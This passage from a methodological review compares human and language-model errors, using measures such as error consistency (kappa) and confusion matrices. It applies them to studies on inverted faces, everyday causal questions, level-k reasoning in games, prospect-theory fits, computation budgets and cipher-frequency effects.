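If the effect of context came from limited computation, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce it, but neither did so reliably. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less affected than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as affected as Gemma 3 4B. Turning on reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models, and significantly increased it in two. Reasoning did produce the predicted change in weights in all four models for one pair of cues, which were instructions to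 focus either on how the product would improve the user's experience or on the practical trade-offs. These cues nearly specify which weights to use, so the result may only show that reasoning helps models follow instructions.

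## Comparing which items are missed and which wrong answers are given

Human-like errors are easiest to recognise when psychologists already know which mistake to expect. For most questions they don't know, but an investigator can still give the same questions to people and to a model and check whether both miss the same ones and give the same wrong answers.

### Error consistency

Two respondents who get most questions right will agree on most of them by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, or κ. If the respondents have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong should be

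expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They both get 70 right and both miss 10, so their observed agreement is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They share 10 errors, compared with 4 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they missed exactly the same 20 questions and −0.25 if they shared no errors.

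A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose a model scores 95% and a person scores 70%, and the person misses every question that the model misses. They agree on 75% of the questions and would agree on 68% by chance, so κ is only 0.22. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. For strong models, it therefore helps to report what share of the model's errors people also make. In this example, that share is 100%, compared with 30% by chance.

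Geirhos and his co-authors compared ten people with sixteen image-recognition networks on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks made errors very similar to each other's, but on two of the three kinds of picture their κ with people was close to zero. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes such low values at least partly to differences in accuracy. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which would limit κ to about 0.56 for a typical person and network.

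Noise also lowers κ. The model in the earlier example has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a test and a 10% chance for each question in the harder half. Two runs of this model agree on 82% of the questions and would agree on 50% by chance, so the model's κ with itself is 0.64. This equals the share of the total variance that lies between questions (0.16/0.25). If a model's errors fell on questions at random, its κ with itself would be zero. An investigator should calculate a model's κ with itself first, because a model that does not agree with itself can't be expected to agree with people.

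### How much people agree with each other

People don't all miss the same questions either, so the usual standard for a model is the agreement among people, called the noise ceiling. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments and compared them with the original ten participants. Between pairs of participants, κ averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

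| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the participants, but only four of those reached the ceiling.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes their typical errors without their individual slips. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of recognising each silhouette in the easier half and a 10% chance for each one in the harder half. Two people then have a κ of 0.64, as calculated above. A model that always recognises the easier half and never the harder half agrees with each person 90% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.8. A κ above the ceiling therefore does not make a model superhuman. When Athreya and Malladi compared each participant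 with the other nine, the results ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so even Claude Opus 4.6 was within the human range.

Eighty images are also too few for precise estimates. For two respondents with an accuracy of 75% and a κ of 0.5, the 95% interval around κ extends about 0.2 in each direction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines in such studies is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to rank models.

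The ceiling also depends on the conditions. Participants in the silhouette experiment saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. In *HumanVQA* (2026), people answered questions about images, and a participant's κ with the others was 0.63 and 0.51 in two conditions without time pressure, but only 0.37 and 0.39 when they saw the image briefly. The best models reached about 0.4, which would look fully human-like only in comparison with the participants who saw the image briefly.

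### An example with words

*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used questions with no correct answer. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. Individuals often disagreed, but the group's preferences were stable. When the researchers split the participants into random halves, the two halves' choices correlated at about 0.85 across the 50 questions.

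Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, agreed with individual participants on 49% to 59% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Always picking the majority's choice would give at most about 71%, judging by the published figures on how divided people were. An older program that compares words by their letter sequences reached 66%, which suggests that people's choices followed a pattern that the language models mostly missed.

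Low agreement with people could mean that the models had stable preferences that people do not share, but the repeated runs suggest that noise played a large part. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on 32% of the questions with one prompt and 16% with another. Choosing at random between two answers would give 25%. Low agreement is evidence of different processing only if the model's answers are stable.

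### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

Error consistency only records whether each answer was right or wrong. If Models A and C missed the same puzzles, their κ would be 1, even though one answers "30 days" and the other "10 days". The next step is therefore to compare the wrong answers.

The usual tool for comparing wrong answers is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each correct answer and a column for each possible response. Each cell shows how often respondents gave that response when that answer was correct. Geirhos and colleagues object that such tables combine results from different items. Suppose two respondents look at the same 100 pictures of cats and each mistakes 10 of them for dogs, with no picture missed by both. Their confusion matrices are identical, yet their κ is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11. It is best to use both confusion matrices and κ.

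Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, used confusion matrices to compare people with GPT-4o, then a leading model. Both chose which of four words described a person's emotion from a photograph of the area around the eyes. The researchers showed the photographs upright and upside down, because people find inverted faces harder to read.

The researchers used two tests. The older one has 36 photographs and is so widely used that GPT-4o may have seen it in training. The newer one has 37 photographs and came out after GPT-4o's training data ended. On the newer test, GPT-4o did 200 runs with upright photographs and 200 with inverted ones. The researchers also recruited 400 people, so that 200 saw each photograph upright and 200 saw it inverted.

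On the older test, inverting the photographs divided the odds of a correct answer by 1.99 for people and by 11.67 for GPT-4o. If both had started at 70% accuracy, people would have fallen to 54% and GPT-4o to 17%. On the newer test, GPT-4o was more accurate than people when the faces were upright. When the faces were inverted, its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, while people's stayed above it.

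The researchers then analysed the errors on the newer test in three ways.

**Error concentration** measures how much wrong answers cluster on one option. The researchers ranked the three wrong options from most to least common and fitted a curve in which each option's share is e^(−λ) times the previous one's. If the shares are 57%, 29% and 14%, each is about half the one before, so λ is about ln 2, or 0.69. If the shares are equal, λ is 0. GPT-4o's errors were much more concentrated than people's, both upright and inverted.

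**Similarity of error structure** is the correlation between the error cells of two confusion matrices. People made very similar errors on upright and inverted faces. GPT-4o's errors on the two were only weakly similar, and its errors on inverted faces also had little in common with people's. For example, people most often mistook "threatening" for "angry" in both orientations. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces, but with inverted faces it systematically answered "scared", which was the least common error among people.

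**Information in errors** measures how much a wrong answer reveals about which emotion the photograph showed. Suppose a respondent mistakes threatening faces for angry ones and tired faces for bored ones. The errors still tell the two kinds of face apart. If the respondent called both kinds "serious", the errors would be just as concentrated but would not distinguish them. The formula is

information in errors = (I − I_flat) / (I_conc − I_flat),

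where I is the information that all the answers carry about the emotion shown. I_flat is what they would carry if the errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, and I_conc is what they would carry if the errors fell on the most revealing ones. GPT-4o scored higher than people both ways up.

Strachan and colleagues conclude that turning a face upside down makes people's processing less efficient without changing its nature, but changes GPT-4o's processing qualitatively.

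### Did GPT-4o process the faces differently?

The comparison of error concentration is unfair to people because it sets 200 runs of GPT-4o, which are more like 200 tests of one person, against 200 different individuals. Suppose that when shown a threatening face, a third of people always answer "angry", a third always answer "scared", and a third always choose the remaining wrong option. Their combined errors are spread evenly, so λ is 0 and they look random, even though each person, tested 200 times, would give the same wrong answer every time.

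People repeat their errors in at least some tasks. On everyday causal questions, Studdiford and Lupyan estimate that a person who missed a question once was 3.84 times as likely to miss it again. So the scattered errors in the face study may partly reflect differences between people, each of whom is fairly consistent.

As a control, Strachan and colleagues drew groups of 200 from a separate dataset of more than 9,000 people, matching the average and spread of GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o's errors were still much more concentrated than theirs. This rules out differences in accuracy as the main cause. But two people with the same score can make entirely different mistakes, so the control does not remove the variety between people. A fairer comparison would test each person many times, or combine one run from each of many different models.

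Small numbers of errors can also inflate the concentration measure. If a respondent makes three errors on an emotion and picks the wrong option at random each time, the most common wrong option will account for 63% of the errors on average, not 33%. GPT-4o made fewer errors on upright faces than on inverted ones, which could help explain why its errors looked more concentrated on upright faces.

The change from "angry" to "scared" is better evidence. It is a change in GPT-4o's own answers, so differences between people do not affect it, and the model made so many errors on inverted faces that chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The human results are less certain, because if some people switched from "angry" to "scared" when the face was inverted and equally many switched the other way, the combined results would look unchanged.

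The switch could have other causes. The options for each photograph always appeared in the same order. If GPT-4o tends to choose a certain position when it is unsure, "scared" may have been in that position. Athreya and Malladi found that several small models chose the same position almost every time. Shuffling the options would test this. GPT-4o may also have read the inverted features as if they were upright, which researchers could check by telling the model that the picture was upside down.

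People partly compensate for the rotation, so if GPT-4o failed to do so, it would still be processing the faces differently from people. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4o misread inverted faces in an unusual way, but it does not show that GPT-4o's errors were more consistent than an individual person's. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the model had seen far fewer inverted faces than upright ones in training. In support, they cite work in which training image-recognition networks on inverted faces reversed the effect.

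### Questions that are easy for people and hard for models

Current models still fail some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, for example how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. Eighteen models answered each question six times, and the best five were right in 96% to 98% of runs.

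Four people also tried one version from each group, without a calculator or other tools. They did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Of these categories, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images.

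How the researchers chose the questions may explain part of this reversal. They kept only questions that at least one of five strong models had failed at least once. Models rarely fail at simple arithmetic, so the arithmetic questions that passed this filter may have been unusually fiddly and so harder for people. The human figures also include questions that the researchers later removed because too many people missed them. However, the five models used for selection showed the same order on the full set.

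People's results on individual questions did not predict which ones models would miss. Models scored 89% on questions that all four people solved and 93% on those that three solved. But four people are too few to measure how hard each question is. If each person has a 90% chance of solving a question, all four will solve it 66% of the time and exactly three will 29% of the time. The two groups of questions may therefore have been almost equally hard.

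Models resembled each other more than they resembled people. In groups of four versions where at least three models failed, the version they failed most often accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

On average, about half of the shortfall in the strictest score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it failed only sometimes. Another model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to misreading an image. It attributed 8% to answering a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed detail. These errors look more like the result of a heuristic. Kelly and colleagues checked some of these labels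 by hand but did not validate them systematically.

### Questions that both people and models miss

Studdiford and Lupyan found much more similar errors between people and language models. They gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The expected answer is colder, but people and models often chose warmer.

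People and models were also both sensitive to details that should not have mattered. If Chicago is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. Both were more likely to get this right for a distant city than for a painting. Across 22 groups of questions, sorted by topic and format, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people.

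Averages over groups can hide disagreement about individual questions. In a follow-up that changed only the object in each scenario, the correlation for single questions was 0.40. Human accuracy varied widely in this test. For example, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said so when the object was stew.

Some of these shared errors may be sensible guesses. Someone who mentions stew and then a stove is probably about to heat the stew, even if the text leaves the stew on the table. People and models may both be filling in what the writer is likely to have meant. If so, the answer key marks some answers wrong that would be reasonable in ordinary conversation. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely answer.

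The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people and 61% for Gemma 4 12B. The resemblance declined partly because a model that makes few errors can share only a few of people's errors.

These results don't contradict *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly and her co-authors looked for questions that models fail and people find easy, so their questions were bound to show differences between the two. Studdiford and Lupyan's questions often describe one object and mention an event that would affect a different one, which makes a wrong answer tempting to anyone who relies on familiar associations. How human-like a model's errors appear depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a result from one set may not carry over to another.

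### Why similar errors don't prove similar methods

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, separates the others into those that belong before and after it, and repeats this on each part. Mergesort sorts small pieces of the list and combines them. Both always produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs would not distinguish them.

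The researchers say that an error consistency (κ) of zero implies different strategies, but this holds only for errors that repeat. A model that makes purely random slips has a κ of zero with itself across two runs, even though it uses the same strategy in both.

Changing the input can also make models' errors more like people's. Low-pass filtering, which blurs an image by removing fine detail, did this for vision models in the study named after the technique. Some differences between people and models may therefore come from the information they use, even if they process it in similar ways.

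Language models may also repeat human mistakes that they picked up from their training text. When Studdiford and Lupyan tested a simple version of this idea by accounting for how common the word sequences were, models' results still predicted human accuracy.

Some of the models' attention heads, components that pass information between different parts of the text, responded mainly to the particular objects in a question, such as Chicago or a painting. Others responded mainly to the relation between the objects, such as "north of". Switching off the object-sensitive heads made Gemma 4 12B's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

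The researchers take this as evidence that people and models both reason by matching patterns. The experiment supports this for Gemma, because they changed the mechanism and measured the effect on the answers. The claim about people still rests on the similarity of the errors, because the researchers could not switch off the corresponding parts of a participant's brain.

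## Testing whether limited computation explains the errors

If a model's errors come from bounded rationality, they should be more common on questions that require more steps and less common when the model can do more computation. They should also occur mainly where a procedure that uses less computation gives the wrong answer.

A higher error rate on longer problems is weak evidence by itself that limited computation explains the errors, because random slips also accumulate with every step. The wrong answers are more informative, because a model that stops after six steps should give the answer those steps lead to, while random slips should lead to many different answers. This difference is visible in some games, where each number of steps leads to a different move.

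### Level-k reasoning

In one well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player does not think about the others, and researchers usually assume that such players average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level 1 and picks 22.2. In general, a level-k player chooses the best response to level k − 1 players. As k increases, the pick approaches 0. Everyone picking 0 is the Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own pick.

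People's guesses average about 37. The cognitive hierarchy is a related account in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a typical human value of 1.5 for the average number of steps, which would put about 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. *CHBench* (2025) fits both accounts to language models.

The estimated depth of reasoning depends on what we assume level 0 guesses. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the older Qwen 2.5 models on the guessing game. The largest one guessed about 44.4 at every temperature. That is less than one step of reasoning if level 0 guesses 50, but two steps if level 0 guesses 100, because 100 × (2/3)² ≈ 44.4.

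### How a noise parameter can hide limited depth

Players also make mistakes, so researchers often combine level-k reasoning with quantal response, in which better moves are more likely but not certain:

P(s) = exp(λu(s)) / sum over all moves s′ of exp(λu(s′)).

Here u(s) is the payoff the player expects from move s, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a very high λ the player almost always makes the best move. Noise can also affect what players expect others to do. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) uses a single parameter for errors in both beliefs and choices.

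Fitting quantal response can make systematic errors look like random noise. Suppose a model plays 100 games with two options each, and the better option is always worth $1 more. One step of reasoning finds the better option in 75 games, and the other 25 require two steps. The model always stops after one step, so it gets the same 75 games right and the same 25 wrong on every run. An investigator who fits quantal response to the total score will find λ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which describes a player who errs at random in a quarter of all games. Repeating each game would show that the errors always occur in the same games, and comparing the one-step games with the two-step ones would show that they occur only when a second step is needed.

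The order of the options can mislead an investigator in the same way. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on matching pennies, where one player wins more if the two choices match and the other wins more if they differ. With the basic prizes, both players should choose at random, giving each option an equal chance. As the matching player, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 runs. Because Foster had listed each option first equally often, the model chose each one half the time, which looks like perfect randomness.

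Foster then made one of the matching player's prizes eight times the basic amount. In equilibrium this player should still choose at random, because the opponent will adjust. But the models, with reasoning turned on, chose the option with the big prize in 95% to 99.7% of runs, much like the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. A level-1 player would do the same, since against a random opponent this option pays 4.5 times the basic amount on average and the other pays 1.5 times. With the original prizes both options pay 1.5 times the basic amount, so a level-1 player would have no reason to prefer either, and the order of the options could determine its choice. However, a model that simply picks the largest number would also choose the option with the big prize.

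### Games in which every depth looks different

In some games, an investigator cannot determine a player's depth of reasoning from its choices, however many runs they collect. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players dividing a pool of items. Each player claims some items, and both get what they claimed only if the pool can cover both claims. The best response is to claim everything the other player leaves. Suppose the pool holds five books and three hats, and a level-0 player claims four books and one hat. A level-1 player claims the remaining book and two hats. A level-2 player expects that claim, so it claims four books and one hat, the same as the level-0 player.

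This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no one could use the data to tell the explanations apart, even in principle. To avoid it, Zhang and Sarkar require a different move for each depth they want to measure. In a game with a limited range of whole numbers, the sequence of moves must eventually repeat, so each such game can only measure depth up to some maximum.

Their new game, Ring 11–20, has five players in a circle. Each picks a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. If level 0 picks 20, the moves for levels 0 to 9 are

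20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

The choice jumps from 11 to 18 because undercutting is no longer worthwhile. If both neighbours pick 11, choosing 8 gives 8 + 10 = 18, choosing 20 gives 20, and choosing 18 gives 18 + 3 = 21. All ten numbers are different, and level 10 returns to 20.

The jumps also make it possible to detect a model that extrapolates instead of computing each move. A model that noticed the first few moves falling by 3 and kept subtracting 3 would continue with 8, 5 and 2, none of which is in the sequence. Zhang and Sarkar's other three games don't allow this check, because their moves change by a constant amount for at least nine steps, so a model could work out one step and extrapolate the rest.

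### Four models and ten levels

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models against opponents from level 0 to level 9, so the correct depth ranged from 1 to 10. Each model played each game 20 times against each opponent. In one condition, the prompt stated or described the opponent's level. In the other, the model had to work out the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4-Pro, told the level | All four models, shown past moves |
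|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

(The figures are the share of correct moves. The last column uses the most predictable opponents. The Ring results leave out depth 10, where the correct move is the same as level 0's.)

When the models knew the level, three of them did well even at depths far beyond the roughly four steps people reach in comparable experiments. Sonnet's errors were very regular. Beyond depth 4 it usually played one level too low, and 91% to 100% of its moves were within one level of the correct depth. Zhang and Sarkar checked its chain of thought and found that it worked out the best responses correctly but took the wrong number of steps.

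A model that ran out of computation should fall further behind as the problem gets longer. Sonnet stayed one level behind, so although its errors look like limited depth, it may have matched the opponent's level instead of going one above it. Its errors also began where the prompt switched from describing opponents in ordinary language to giving them a level number. Gemma's errors fit a computational limit better, since they occurred mainly at depths 9 and 10, though in the Nash demand game the tenth step also follows a different rule from the earlier ones.

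### Inferring the opponent's level from past moves

Accuracy fell sharply in two games when models had to infer the opponent's level. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves by quantal response, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ set to 1, 3 or 10. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-2 opponent's best move is 66. Under the quantal response formula, the opponent plays 66 about 9% of the time at λ = 1, 29% at λ = 3 and 95% at λ = 10.

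The researchers conclude that models are much worse at inferring depth than at reasoning to a stated depth. But they count an answer as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most likely move, which may not be the best response when the opponent's moves vary. In the Nash demand game, two players claim shares of a prize of 20. If the claims total more than 20, the player with the smaller claim gets 80% of it and the other player gets nothing. At λ = 10, a level-2 opponent claims 18 about 43% of the time and almost always claims less otherwise. Claiming 17, which counts as correct, earns 5.8 on average, while claiming 14 earns 10.0.

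The same problem affects the modified 11–20 game, in which players pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent. Against the deepest opponent, the models picked 70 in 64 of 80 runs, which Zhang and Sarkar treat as a failure to pick 50. But this opponent plays 52 only about 76% of the time, so picking 50 earns 68.3 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from picking 70. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect sensible play, and a fairer test would score each move against the past moves the model saw.

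Models were more accurate when their chain of thought described the opponent as reasoning about them. DeepSeek, for example, was correct in 21% of such runs and 10% of its other runs. Thinking about the opponent's reasoning may help, or it may just make models more likely to follow the level-by-level recipe that the scoring rewards.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the mechanism

Researchers also fit statistical models to choices between gambles. The best known is prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, feel losses more strongly and misjudge small probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) fitted a four-parameter version to the choices of 20 language models and 360 people. The parameters cover attitude to risk, distortion of probabilities, and how decisively the chooser picks the better option among gains and among losses.

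The fits were tested on choices held back from the fitting. For gambles with stated probabilities, predicted and actual choices correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 for three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.55 to 0.87 for four conversational models and 0.79 for people. When the gambles appeared as histories of past outcomes, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.98 for the reasoning models, 0.45 to 0.58 for the conversational models and 0.53 for people.

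The reasoning models came close to always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. Prospect theory includes this behavior as a special case, with no distortion and very high decisiveness, so it could predict the models' choices without any of the human biases it was designed to explain. Its predictive accuracy therefore doesn't show that reasoning models follow the theory more closely than people do.

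Very different parameters can also fit equally well. In the standard version, one parameter measures how strongly a person feels losses and another measures decisiveness. When every outcome is a loss, only their product matters, so values of 2 and 3 predict the same choices as values of 1 and 6. Ge and colleagues found that this version and their own fitted about equally well. But with 1 as risk-neutral, the standard version gave a risk parameter of 0.04, which is extreme risk aversion, while theirs gave 0.87.

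Decisiveness can also hide other influences on a choice. Which gamble came first strongly affected the conversational models' choices, but none of the four parameters accounts for order, so a preference for the first gamble looks like indecision. Ge and colleagues treat the fit as a description of behaviour, not a mechanism.

### Do models use computation sensibly?

A more direct test is to change how much work a problem requires or how much computation is available. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on finding which two variables determine an outcome, models mostly checked each pair in turn when there were only a few variables. With more variables, they increasingly went through the observations one at a time and eliminated pairs that no longer fitted.

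The models used elimination less often when it was less efficient. Suppose there are 16 variables, which form 120 pairs, and eight of the variables are switched on. If the outcome requires both variables in a pair to be on, one positive result leaves 28 possible pairs. If it requires exactly one to be on, a positive result leaves 64. DeepSeek models used elimination less for rules that require exactly one, and Qwen models almost never used it.

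Hu and colleagues interpret this as resource rationality that emerges without any explicit reward for saving computation. The pattern fits, but models could also have learned from training text which method people use for which kind of problem. Hu and colleagues did not compare how much computation the two methods require on the same problem, which should determine the choice under the theory. A stronger test would penalize one method more, for example through a penalty for each token, and see whether models switched.

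In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) limited computation directly. Six leading models worked on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one computation budget for the whole set. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model typically used without a limit. In tests without tools, every model solved more problems in every subject with the larger budget. This supports the idea that computation limited performance, though some of the effect is automatic, because a model that used up its budget could not finish its answers.

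The researchers then tested whether the models had divided their budgets well. They ran each problem separately at several budgets and used the results to calculate the best division. With that division, the models would have solved more problems in 71 of 72 comparisons and the same number in the other. For example, DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 2.3 of six mathematics problems with the smaller budget and no tools, but would have solved 3.9 with the best division.

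The comparison favours the calculated division, which uses results the model could not know in advance and tends to select problems on which the model was lucky, because it relies on only five runs per budget. If a model's true success rate is 60% at each of four budgets, the highest of the four observed rates will average about 81%. Even an equal split beat three or four of the six models at the larger budget (the paper gives both figures). But under the equal split, a problem counted as solved if any of several runs succeeded within its share of the budget. A problem with a 30% success rate would count as solved 83% of the time with five runs.

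The effect of order does not depend on these calculations. The problems appeared in random order, yet without tools the first one took up 21% to 53% of a model's output under the smaller budget, compared with 17% for an equal share. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets. Resource-rational models would have used more computation where it helped most, regardless of position, so these models were limited by computation but did not allocate it well.

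More computation doesn't remove every error. In Sun and colleagues' shopping experiments, context still had an influence when models reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues found that a model's longer runs were more variable than its shorter ones but about as accurate.

### Are a model's limits different in kind?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that models and people are bounded in different ways. In its account, people deviate from a game's textbook solution because they cannot do the full calculation. A model should deviate very little in a well-known game, because its training text contains the solution and it can skip the calculation. In a new game it has to compute, but it is limited by its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and the patterns in its training data, while a person is more likely to be limited by working memory, attention and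 emotion.

Teo proposes four tests for whether a gap has the structure he expects human limits to produce, but he reports no data from them. Each test's result would also have an alternative explanation that an experiment would need to rule out.

| Test | What a human-like gap should show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on conditions | The gap changes with the stakes, the wording or how identifiable the opponent is | A model can respond to the same cues for other reasons |
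| Asymmetry | The gap is skewed in the direction a theory predicts, with a skewness above 0.5 | Noise near the end of a scale is skewed too, since nobody can guess below 0 in the guessing game |
| Dependence on the past | In repeated games, each choice depends on the previous one, even after accounting for the state of the game | A model with earlier rounds in its prompt may simply repeat itself |
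| Stability across paraphrases | The gap varies little over at least five wordings | Any firm habit would also be stable |

Teo expects a model's own gap to change with its computing budget, to jump when the text approaches the maximum length, and not to depend on who the opponent is. These predictions are more useful for diagnosis because an investigator can change a model's budget while keeping the game the same.

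There is already evidence against his prediction for well-known games. In a study he cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The textbook solution is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports similar problems in rock-paper-scissors, where six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, played against programs that followed simple rules. Against one program, people won about 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about 6.4 more than they won. The models did better than people against another program, so they could exploit some patterns but not others.

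### Retrieval and new games

The claim that models retrieve solutions has some support. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model solved famous games perfectly but did much worse on random payoff tables without names or stories. With four attempts at each game, it came close to the equilibrium in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Choosing the option with the best worst case would have solved 72%, 74% and 28%, respectively.

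But the model could learn a more general method. After training on solved games with two or three options, it succeeded on 61% of new games with five options. The test also required answers in a strict format, and a larger Qwen model gave a valid answer only 8% of the time, so poor results do not always mean poor reasoning.

Ring 11–20 is stronger evidence against pure retrieval. The game was new, and subtracting the same number each time would not produce many of the correct moves, yet Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4-Pro made the correct move in about 86% of runs when the opponent's level was known. They must have worked out many of these moves from the payoffs. Because the prompts told them that each level responds to the one below, the result shows that they could carry out this procedure in a new game, but not that they would use it without being told.

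Changing the payoffs of a well-known game tests both possibilities at once. In the original 11–20 game, players request an amount from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player, so people often choose 17, 18 or 19. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version that instead rewards requesting more than the other player. The sensible request is then 20, and a model that still chose 17 to 19 would probably be following the familiar solution to the original game.

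## Text frequency effects and evidence from inside the model

GPT-4o's tendency to read inverted threatening faces as "scared" can be labeled "not human-like", but that label doesn't help anyone predict which pictures the model will misread next. Predicting errors requires a theory of how the model works. The best-developed theory of this kind starts from the main task in a language model's training, which is to predict text.

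### Predicting errors from training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would do worse on tasks that rarely appear in text, and worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text. They expected both effects even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, by which

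P(answer given question) is proportional to P(question given answer) × P(answer).

Suppose a coded message stands for "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" No other sentence could produce those letters, so the first term alone would determine the answer of a model that had fully mastered the code. A model that had learned the code less well might treat the letters as 20 times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at that point in ordinary text, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. The theory requires only that training pushes a model toward similar results, not that the model does this calculation.

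### The shift-cipher experiment

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and tutorials often use 1 or 3, but other shifts are rare. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that shift ciphers make a good test because how often a shift appears in text does not depend on how many steps it takes, and because the investigator can choose any string as the answer.

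McCoy and colleagues gave two models 100 sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts, and always stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. Other pairs of tasks showed similar gaps:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
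| Join one letter from each word | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
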